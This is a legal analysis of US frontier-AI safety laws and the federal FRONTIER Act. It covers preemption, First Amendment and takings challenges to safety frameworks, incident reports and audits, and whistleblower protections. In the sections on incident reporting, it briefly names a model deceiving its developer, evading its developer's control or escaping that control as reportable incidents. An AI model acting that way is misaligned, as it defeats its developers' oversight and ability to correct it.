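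Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), because it would turn the floor set by state rules into a federal ceiling. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it would sacrifice state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in July, thought that the bill as written would do more harm than good.

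### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan answered some of these objections in a second bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). They introduced it on July 23 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes auditing of AI companies, welcomed its "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The preemption covers a narrower subject, but it has no three-year limit.

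Under section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state may "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning their disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how they manage that risk, or their reports of incidents to government.

Whether the clause overrides the three state laws could depend on the word "new." The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which already exist. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and that the clause only stops states from adding more. It could also argue that "new" means going beyond the federal requirements, in which case states could keep rules that duplicate them.

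Precedent is divided on how to resolve that ambiguity. In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), the Supreme Court wrote that when a preemption clause has more than one plausible reading, courts ordinarily choose the one that displaces less state law. In *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), it applied no presumption in the states' favor because the statute contained an express preemption clause. Judges who rely on the text would give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office, so Congress should delete the word if it wants to displace the existing laws.

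The table assumes that the sponsors' reading prevails.

| State duty | Would section 9 displace it? | Federal duty under H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Publish one that meets federal minimum requirements |
| Follow the framework | Unclear | Follow it |
| Publish a transparency report | Mostly | Publish a similar report |
| Yearly audit (Illinois) | Yes | Yearly audit; the largest developers must also hire a federally licensed verifier |
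| Report incidents | Yes | Report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| File a statement and pay a fee (New York, Illinois) | Probably | File and pay, with a penalty of $10,000 a day |
| Protect whistleblowers (California, Illinois) | No | None |

**Safety frameworks.** Section 9 covers the "disclosure" of a developer's policies and practices, so California could no longer make a developer publish its framework. But the section doesn't clearly cover following a framework, which is conduct. California could argue that a court should strike only the word "publish" from SB 53 and leave the duties to write, implement and comply with a framework. A developer would reply that Congress meant to replace the whole scheme. However, the federal bill also requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so it would be hard to argue that a state penalty for the same violation conflicts with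 it.

The same gap would leave room for much tougher laws, so the bill would, oddly, displace the states' mild transparency rules more clearly than an outright ban. New York, for example, might be able to bring back the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models that it dropped from the RAISE Act, because such a ban is not a disclosure, an audit or a report. A developer would have to argue that the ban was an obstacle to the federal scheme, which lets the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill makes that power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on this ground, but it does not apply that limit to states.

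**Transparency reports.** Section 9 clearly covers test results and risk assessments. It covers disclosures about a model's other characteristics only if they relate to assessing, monitoring, communicating or reducing catastrophic risk. A state could probably still require a developer to publish a contact address and a list of the languages its model supports.

The clause clearly covers the Illinois audit, because it names outside checks on a developer's compliance with rules about catastrophic risk. The federal audit is almost identical to the Illinois one. Section 9 also mentions any "registration" that a state requires as a condition of developing a model. This probably covers the New York and Illinois filings, although the word appears in a paragraph about outside audits.

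States would lose their own incident-reporting rules, but a state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports. The attorney general could then sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. The federal definition of an incident is also broader. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one is hurt, whereas the state laws require a report only if someone is killed or injured.

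California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would remain in force because the three areas concern what "a developer" discloses or reports, not what an employee tells the attorney general. The federal bill would not duplicate these protections, because its sponsors dropped the whistleblower provisions in the June draft.

The savings clauses preserve four kinds of state law:

- **General laws that do not target AI developers.** California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws fit this description, so its suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack could probably continue.
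- **Rules for people and companies that use or deploy AI.** States may rely on consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal and privacy law, as long as they impose no substantive obligations on developers over a model's development, training, evaluation or release.
- **Laws protecting minors.** These include rules on age verification, parental controls and content that promotes self-harm, which answers part of Haworth's objection.
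- **Rules for the state's own purchases and use of AI.** California could refuse to buy from a developer that did not publish a framework to its liking. A developer with large state contracts might then follow a rule that California could no longer impose by law.

H.R. 9925 would also create two temporary gaps, because Section 9 has no delayed start and preemption would begin as soon as the bill became law. Developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting system. On the sponsors' reading, the largest developers might have no enforceable duty to publish a framework anywhere in the country for up to a year.

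The other gap concerns models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, which include most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. The bill uses the same threshold as the states and lets federal officials raise it but not lower it. But section 9 bars states from requiring reports of safety incidents involving any "AI model," whatever its size. A state could not require a report when a smaller model escaped its developer's control, and federal law would not require one either. States would have a better argument for requiring safety frameworks for smaller models. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so such a requirement might fall outside the clause.

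### Floors, ceilings and the November revision

Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act in November without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would not preempt stronger state laws, so federal law would be a floor. If Congress set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, for example, a state could still require a shorter one.

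| State deadline | Federal floor | Federal ceiling | H.R. 9925, as its sponsors read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days (California) | Gives way to 72 hours | Gives way to 72 hours | Displaced |
| 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Stands | Stands | Displaced |
| 24 hours for every incident (hypothetical) | Stands | Displaced | Displaced |

As its sponsors read it, H.R. 9925 would go further than an ordinary ceiling by displacing even state duties identical to the federal ones.

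A federal ceiling would give developers one set of rules and prevent the most plausible future burden, a series of separately licensed state audits. It would also stop one large state from setting policy for everyone. A floor would leave states free to respond when federal rules fall behind the technology. California's compute threshold, for example, became doubtful little more than a year after the state enacted it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. That record weakens the case for an urgent ceiling. By imposing one, Congress would also lose a source of definitions and duties for its own bills, since H.R. 9925 takes most of its own from state laws.

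Two other bills would not preempt stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding safety standards. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but stronger state laws could continue to apply in the meantime. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A licensing law like this needs an especially clear savings clause preserving state law, because without one a developer could argue that Congress had taken over the regulation of AI model safety, as it did with nuclear reactors.

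A federal floor would not necessarily protect state laws from commerce clause challenges. In *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), New Hampshire tried to keep cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents, relying on a clause in the Federal Power Act that preserved states' "lawful authority" over exports of such power. The Supreme Court held that the clause only kept the federal act from displacing state law and did not permit states to burden interstate commerce. A frontier AI bill that merely preserved stronger state laws would likewise leave the Illinois audit open to Pike balancing. A state would get the protection South Carolina had in *Prudential* only if Congress authorized such burdens in unmistakable terms.

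None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate was working on a draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

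Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Democrats feared Republicans would push a bill through after the November elections, before the new Congress took office. No such vote is known. Every pending bill lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will then control Congress. Democratic control and the recent bills make a federal floor more likely than it was in June, though President Trump could veto one.

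### Can Congress forbid state laws without replacing them?

Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. This is the anti-commandeering rule, and its leading modern case is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law forbade most states to authorize sports betting, though it did not make sports betting a federal crime. In 2014, New Jersey repealed its ban on sports betting at casinos and racetracks. The sports leagues sued, arguing that the repeal amounted to authorization.

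The Supreme Court struck down the federal law. Justice Alito wrote that Congress commands a state legislature just as much when it forbids a law as when it requires one. He distinguished valid preemption, which requires a federal law that rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private actors.

A preemption clause can be valid even if it is worded as an order to states. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 says that no state may enforce a law related to airlines' prices, routes or services, but Justice Alito read it as giving airlines a federal right to operate "subject only to certain (federal) constraints." Section 9 of H.R. 9925 has similar wording and should pass the same test, since the rest of the bill sets rules for developers. The bill also does not commandeer state attorneys general, because they may choose whether to take part in enforcing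 it.

A bare moratorium like the one in 2025 is a closer case. It would have set no safety rules for developers, so states could argue that it regulated only the states, as the betting law did. Airlines still had to obey federal safety rules after deregulation, whereas developers would have had a right with no matching federal constraints. States could add that the anti-commandeering rule helps voters know whom to hold responsible, and that a Congress that blocks state rules without writing its own avoids the difficult choices about AI safety.

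Defenders of a moratorium have a good argument that it would give AI developers a right they could assert in court, because it would keep states from imposing restrictions on them. The betting law in *Murphy* kept states from lifting a restriction, so it gave private businesses no such right. Congress took the same approach in the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which has barred most states from taxing internet access since 1998, with no federal tax in its place. No court is known to have struck down that act under *Murphy*. The Supreme Court also wrote in *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983) that a federal decision to leave a subject unregulated can displace state law as fully as a decision to regulate it.

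Defenders of a moratorium would probably win. The argument about voter confusion is weaker than it sounds, because people who wanted state AI rules would know that Congress had blocked them. Congress could also reduce the legal risk by stating that developers have a right to build and sell models free of specified state requirements. *Murphy* therefore mainly limits how Congress writes a moratorium. It would matter more if a moratorium stopped a state from limiting its own agencies' use of AI, since Congress would then be giving the state orders about its own affairs. H.R. 9925 avoids this problem by preserving states' control over their own purchases and use of AI.

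Congress could instead offer money to states that agree not to regulate, as the Senate's version of the 2025 moratorium did. A condition Congress wrote into a new grant would avoid the main weakness of Trump's order, which relies on conditions Congress never approved. The condition would still have to satisfy the other limits in *Dole*, and a state could refuse the money and keep its law.

### How SB 53 makes room for a federal standard

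California's SB 53 already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document to replace the state's rules on incident reports. The federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not have to require any reports to California.

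A developer that wants to use this option declares its intent to the office. It then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates SB 53 if it does not. California could therefore enforce voluntary federal guidance, which has no penalties of its own, against a developer that chose to follow it. If the federal standard later stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation. California is not known to have designated any standard yet.

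The incident-reporting duty in H.R. 9925 would probably qualify as a federal substitute under California's SB 53, since it is stricter than the state's own. But if the sponsors' reading of section 9 prevailed, there would be no California reporting duty left to satisfy. Substitution would be more useful if federal law set only a minimum standard, because a developer could then satisfy both governments with a single report to the Commerce Department. The developer would still owe California a published framework, transparency reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, because SB 53 allows a federal substitute only for incident reports.

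## Do published safety frameworks and incident reports violate the First Amendment?

A state law that survives every commerce clause challenge can still violate the First Amendment. The dormant commerce clause seldom threatens a neutral law that costs companies little, but the First Amendment protects the choice of whether to speak, so even an inexpensive requirement can violate it. For example, a federal judge in New Mexico temporarily blocked the state from requiring a label on products intentionally made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*.

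In most compelled speech cases, the state has to justify its law, whereas under Pike balancing the challenger has the burden of proof, so missing evidence helps the state. Challengers can also get a preliminary injunction more easily in speech cases, because courts treat even a brief loss of speech rights as irreparable harm.

Business groups challenged California's climate disclosure laws under the Commerce Clause, the Supremacy Clause and the First Amendment. The trial judge dismissed the first two claims in February 2025, but in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that large parts of the laws probably violate the First Amendment.

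### Three levels of review

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a state to pass. The state must prove that its law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest. If a less restrictive alternative would work, the state must use it. Courts generally apply this test to laws that single out speech for its content, including laws that force someone to deliver a particular message.

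Courts review rules on commercial speech less strictly. Commercial speech usually means speech that only proposes a sale, but in closer cases judges ask whether the speech is an advertisement, refers to a particular product and has an economic motive. In *Central Hudson v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. The Court applied a test called intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial state interest without regulating more speech than necessary.

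*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set a more lenient test for some disclosures. An Ohio lawyer told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under this test, a state may require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

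The Supreme Court limited *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), which both sides of a frontier AI case would cite. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones that opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is controversial. But the Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

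### Two California laws on online content

A 2022 California law required social media companies with at least $100 million in revenue to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what they had done about posts flagged in those categories. Violations could cost up to $15,000 a day. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law because companies only had to describe policies they already had.

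The Ninth Circuit reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024). Judge Milan Smith accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but distinguished them from the platform's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them. He reasoned that whether a post about election fraud counts as misinformation is a political judgment, even if a company has written its answer into a policy. Otherwise, a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations because some customers might care.

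The court applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reports could pass it. Smith suggested that a state might instead ask companies whether they moderate certain kinds of speech, without making them define the terms. In a footnote, he left open whether California could make companies publish their terms of service and describe how they enforce them, if the law named no controversial categories. The frontier laws are more like this kind of requirement.

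Nineteen days earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), Smith had written a similar opinion about California's children's online safety law. Before offering a new feature that children were likely to use, a company had to assess whether the feature could expose them to harmful content and plan how to reduce that risk. The company had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request, and the state kept it confidential. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny because it made companies give opinions about harmful content and pushed them to censor it for the state. The court vacated most of the injunction against the rest of the law, Legal Newsline reports.

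*NetChoice* is unhelpful to the states on one point, since the court rejected the argument that requiring a report does not compel speech if the report is confidential. But the court also said that requiring a company to report other kinds of risk from its services might be acceptable. It objected because the company had to report the risk of exposure to speech the state disliked, which is different from the risk that a model's weights are stolen or that a model evades its developer's control.

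### The climate disclosure ruling

The most recent and most relevant decision is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the business groups' suit against the California Air Resources Board over two 2023 laws. SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. By the court's count, roughly 1,971 companies must report under the first law and 2,675 under the second, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

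On November 9, 2026, a divided panel reached different results for different disclosures:

| Disclosure | Level of review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from a company's own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy it buys (Scope 2) | Intermediate | Probably valid |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and others (Scope 3) | Strict | Probably invalid |
| Climate-related financial risks (SB 261) | Strict | Probably invalid |

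Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote that Scope 1 and 2 emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets," according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The disclosures give investors useful facts about a company's own operations, and companies don't have to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy. The court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied, because the disclosures passed intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test. California had studies showing that mandatory reporting of this kind cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

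The court thought that Scope 3 emissions, which come from other people's conduct, were too remote from the reporting company's own business for their disclosure to be commercial speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that SB 261 also failed because it required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject, made within a framework the state prescribed.

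The court also thought California had less restrictive options than SB 261, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. By that reasoning, a law that makes companies discuss a danger may be harder to defend under the First Amendment than one that orders them to reduce it. A binding safety standard for AI models would raise fewer speech problems than SB 53, though it would cost developers more and be easier to challenge under *Pike*.

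The ruling is not final. The trial court must decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3, and if it cannot, it could be struck down too. Either side may also seek further review. No later ruling is known as of early December 2026.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI challenged the law three days before it took effect. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without payment and was too vague.

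On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the act. He found that xAI had described its trade secrets too generally to show that a summary would reveal them. On the First Amendment claim, he reasoned that the act required xAI to disclose facts about datasets rather than its opinions of them, and that consumers could use those facts to evaluate a model.

Bernal held only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) points out. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* therefore overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal court ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

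xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied that facts that help people choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech," MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against government, supported California. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* says that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products.

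xAI renewed its request for a reversal on November 18. By November 28 the Ninth Circuit had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. A win for California would help SB 53 less than it might seem, since the contents of a dataset are easier to classify as fact than an assessment of catastrophic risk. A broad win for xAI would threaten much of SB 53.

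### Applying the cases to the frontier laws

The frontier laws combine duties to speak with duties to act, and courts would probably review the two kinds of duty separately. The table gives predictions under Ninth Circuit precedent, which does not bind judges in New York or Illinois.

| Duty | Likely review | Closest comparison | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a model's release date, languages and uses | *Zauderer* or intermediate | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Valid |
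| Publish the safety procedures in a framework | Intermediate | Policy descriptions left open in *X Corp.* | Probably valid |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Intermediate or strict | SB 261 | Uncertain |
| Follow the framework | Little or none, since this is mostly conduct | Ordinary safety rules | Valid |
| Report incidents confidentially | Intermediate or lower | Oregon's drug price reports | Valid |
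| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Intermediate or strict | *NetChoice* and SB 261 | Uncertain |
| Hire an auditor | Little or none | Financial audits | Valid |
| Publish the audit summary and redacted report | Intermediate | Company financial reports | Probably valid |

### Publishing a framework: opinion or fact?

A challenger would first argue that the framework's subject is controversial. People disagree about whether AI could help cause mass deaths, and a leaked draft of President Trump's order against state AI laws dismissed that danger as speculative. A developer that also considers it speculative must still explain, under headings chosen by the state, how it decides when a model poses that danger. The explanation requires predictions about what criminals will attempt and whether safeguards will stop them, much as SB 261 required predictions about future laws and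 lawsuits.

*X Corp.* supports the comparison. A company that publishes a high danger threshold can be accused of recklessness, and one that publishes a low threshold can seem to admit that its product is dangerous. A challenger could also compare the risk of misuse to Scope 3 emissions, because both depend on what other people do.

Defenders can answer that the laws require a developer to disclose what it does rather than what it believes. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it tests every model for its ability to help make nerve agents, and that two executives must approve each release. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary can still agree that this statement is true. No state requires the developer to repeat a government-written warning, and the developer may write that it considers a catastrophe very unlikely.

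That last point distinguishes the frontier laws from *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). California had required a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. The Ninth Circuit blocked the requirement because scientists disagreed about the danger, which made the warning controversial. A law that made every chatbot display a warning about mass deaths would probably fail for the same reason.

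The statutes also define catastrophic risk by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, so no company has to decide what a politically loaded term such as "hate speech" means. Although other people may misuse a model, a framework describes the developer's own safeguards, so the developer does not have to collect data from its customers, unlike a company reporting its Scope 3 emissions.

Defenders of these laws would still have to show that a framework is commercial speech. A framework isn't an advertisement, and a developer might have no economic reason to publish everything the state requires. But the leading developers published frameworks before any law required them, which suggests they saw some commercial value in it. Business customers and investors may also want to know how a company protects its models. The commercial speech argument is much weaker for a model that only the developer's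 own staff use, because the company is not selling it.

The defenders have the better argument about procedures, which are facts even when the subject is controversial, but the challengers' case is stronger on forecasts. A summary that gives a model's score on a completed test resembles a record of past emissions. An estimate of the chance that the model will contribute to a pandemic is much closer to the disclosures SB 261 requires. States could make their laws less vulnerable to First Amendment challenges by requiring companies to disclose only test methods, results and decisions, though readers would then learn less about why a company thought a model safe to release.

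If strict scrutiny applied, preventing mass deaths would surely be a compelling interest, but the state would have serious difficulty showing that its law was narrowly tailored. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they raised went to charity. The Court noted that the state could instead publish the financial forms that fundraisers already filed. A challenger would argue that California could likewise collect frameworks and publish them itself.

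Even under intermediate scrutiny, the states have weaker evidence than California had for its emissions reports, because no comparable study shows that safety frameworks reduce catastrophic risk. The states could instead rely on their interest in giving the public accurate information about a dangerous technology. Publication directly advances that interest.

New York would defend its law in the Second Circuit, and Illinois in the Seventh. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell*, the Second Circuit upheld Vermont's mercury labels under *Zauderer* and rejected a commerce clause challenge to them. The court did not require Vermont to show that the labels prevented deception, which helps New York. But in *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit struck down Illinois's requirement that sexually explicit video games carry a sticker marked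 "18", because the label conveyed a subjective and controversial opinion. Illinois would answer that a developer writes its own framework rather than displaying a label written by the state.

### False statements about risk

The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A state can punish a company for deceiving its customers, but the prohibition could also cover political speech, such as a chief executive's newspaper article dismissing fears of an AI-made pandemic as nonsense. The First Amendment protects even some false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. SB 53 exempts statements that are made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which should protect most honest skeptics. A judge could solve the rest of the problem by limiting the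 prohibition to commercial statements and official filings.

### Following the framework

Testing models and securing their weights are conduct rather than speech. States can regulate conduct even when the rules slightly affect speech, so requiring developers to take the safety measures they promised raises few First Amendment problems.

A challenger could argue that a state is using safety frameworks to suppress lawful information, since a developer might keep its framework's promises by training a model to withhold information about viruses or explosives. The Ninth Circuit had a similar concern in *NetChoice*, where companies would have had to reduce the risks they reported and would have done so by hiding content. But the frontier laws do not specify what a model must refuse to say. A developer could instead limit dangerous capabilities to verified users or block users who appear to be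 planning an attack. The objection would be much stronger if a state official demanded particular refusals.

If a court struck down only the duty to publish, developers might still have to follow their frameworks, but the public would lose access to them and officials would need another way to learn what they contained.

### Reporting incidents confidentially

The best precedent for incident reports is *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025). Oregon requires drug makers to report costs, profits and reasons for large price increases to a state agency, which publishes most of the information. A trial judge struck down the reporting requirement, but the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were commercial speech and that the requirement passed intermediate scrutiny.

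Judge Lucy Koh distinguished reports to government from messages that a company must deliver to the public. Agencies already require many kinds of reports, including reports of injuries from medical devices, and she saw "compelling reasons" not to presume that such requirements need strict scrutiny. The panel did not have to rely on that view, because it classified Oregon's reports as commercial speech. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part because he thought that making companies explain their pricing strategy compelled noncommercial speech.

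Incident reports should be easier to defend than Oregon's price reports. They are confidential, they go to officials who may need to respond, and they mostly describe past events. Only a report that a model has deceived its developer requires much judgment about future danger. Even then, the developer is reporting its model's behavior and does not have to take a position on public policy.

The regular summaries of risk from internal use are more vulnerable to challenge because they concern harm that may never happen. Keeping them confidential reduces the burden on the developer, but under *NetChoice* it does not remove the First Amendment problem. California's best answer is again that the Ninth Circuit was concerned in that case with risks from speech, not from stolen or uncontrolled software.

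### Hiring an auditor

The Illinois requirement that a developer hire an auditor and open its records mainly regulates conduct, and the auditor's conclusions are the auditor's own speech. The First Amendment matters more when the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, which may include criticism the developer rejects.

A challenger would cite *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that California could not force a utility to include a critical group's newsletter with its bills. Illinois can distinguish that case because an auditor checks the developer's compliance with the statute and its own framework, while the newsletter could discuss any subject its writers chose. Public companies have long had to publish reports from their financial auditors. The developer can also publish a rebuttal.

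The audit requirement would become harder to defend if Illinois told auditors to grade a developer's contribution to human safety or its ethical responsibility. Illinois could reduce the remaining legal risk by publishing the audit reports itself.

### Trade secrets and redaction

The Fifth Amendment bars government from taking private property without just compensation, and it applies to states through the Fourteenth. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the federal government secret data about its pesticides. The Court held that disclosing the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it under a legal promise of confidentiality, but not if the company knew at the time that the government might disclose it.

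Companies have sometimes defeated disclosure laws by arguing that the laws take their trade secrets without compensation, in violation of the Takings Clause. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to give the state each brand's ingredients, which it could then publish. Publication would have let competitors read the companies' secret recipes, destroying most of the recipes' value.

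The frontier laws avoid most of this danger by letting developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets. AB 2013 has no such exemption, so xAI has a better takings claim against that law than it would have against SB 53. None of the three frontier laws requires developers to publish source code or model weights, either. A challenger would need to identify a trade secret that a developer had to reveal despite its right to redact.

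*Stolfi* makes a general challenge even harder in California. Oregon may publish a drug maker's trade secrets if the public interest requires it. Companies had claimed more than 10,500 secrets by December 2023, but the state had never published any of them. Koh rejected the claim that every use of this power would be a taking. The court applied the usual factors for deciding whether a regulation is a taking: its economic impact, the company's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. It found that none of them favored the drug makers.

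Disputes are more likely to arise over particular redactions. A developer might redact its test for detecting bioweapons expertise, and an attorney general might argue that competitors already know the method. A court could settle that dispute without deciding whether the whole act is constitutional.

The right to redact secrets gives a developer much less protection against compelled speech, because the developer still may not omit its approach to catastrophic risk on the ground that it considers the subject politically biased.

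The Illinois audit leaves a narrower trade secret problem. The auditor sees the full documents, but the developer may insist on a confidentiality agreement, and showing a secret to someone bound to protect it does not normally destroy its value. If the auditor leaked a secret, the developer could sue for breach of contract. It would have a much stronger takings claim if Illinois itself published the secret.

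## Are whistleblower protections on firmer ground?

California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report dangers or violations. These rules are easier to defend than the framework and audit requirements, because they regulate how an employer treats its workers, and a developer can obey them without changing a model. New York's frontier act has no such rules, but the state's general labor law protects more people than California's SB 53 does.

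### Whom the laws protect

In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to show why ordinary whistleblower law does little for AI workers. The law mostly protects reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries these workers is legal.

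SB 53 partly fills that gap. It defines a "covered employee" as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Someone who tests models for bioweapons risk qualifies, but an engineer who happens to see the results probably does not. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

A covered employee may report a violation of the act's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and may make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another covered employee with power to investigate or fix the problem. The list leaves out journalists and the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the developers' own incident reports.

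SB 53 protects a warning about danger only if the employee has reason to fear a disaster big enough to count as a catastrophic risk. Suppose a tester at OpenAI had foreseen the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned the attorney general. If the tester expected only a break-in, SB 53 would have protected the warning only if it disclosed a violation.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still calls the act a step forward, partly because it protects internal reports and requires employers to tell workers their rights.

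SB 53 gives covered employees strong remedies. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can order temporary relief on "reasonable cause" to believe a violation occurred, and must consider whether the punishment will deter colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The judge may also award attorney's fees.

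Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. An officer or director accused in a report does not receive it.

Illinois copied most of this and added its emergency management agency to the list of recipients. But the Illinois General Assembly's version leaves out California's rules on proof, temporary relief and fees. It also states that the act creates no private right to sue, and its penalty clause does not mention retaliation. An employee would instead have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amended to forbid retaliation for disclosing violations of the frontier law.

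That amendment does not say who must receive the disclosure. Read literally, it protects an employee who tells a newspaper. SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. Illinois should correct this before the act takes effect in January, because employees may hesitate to report if outsiders could obtain what they wrote.

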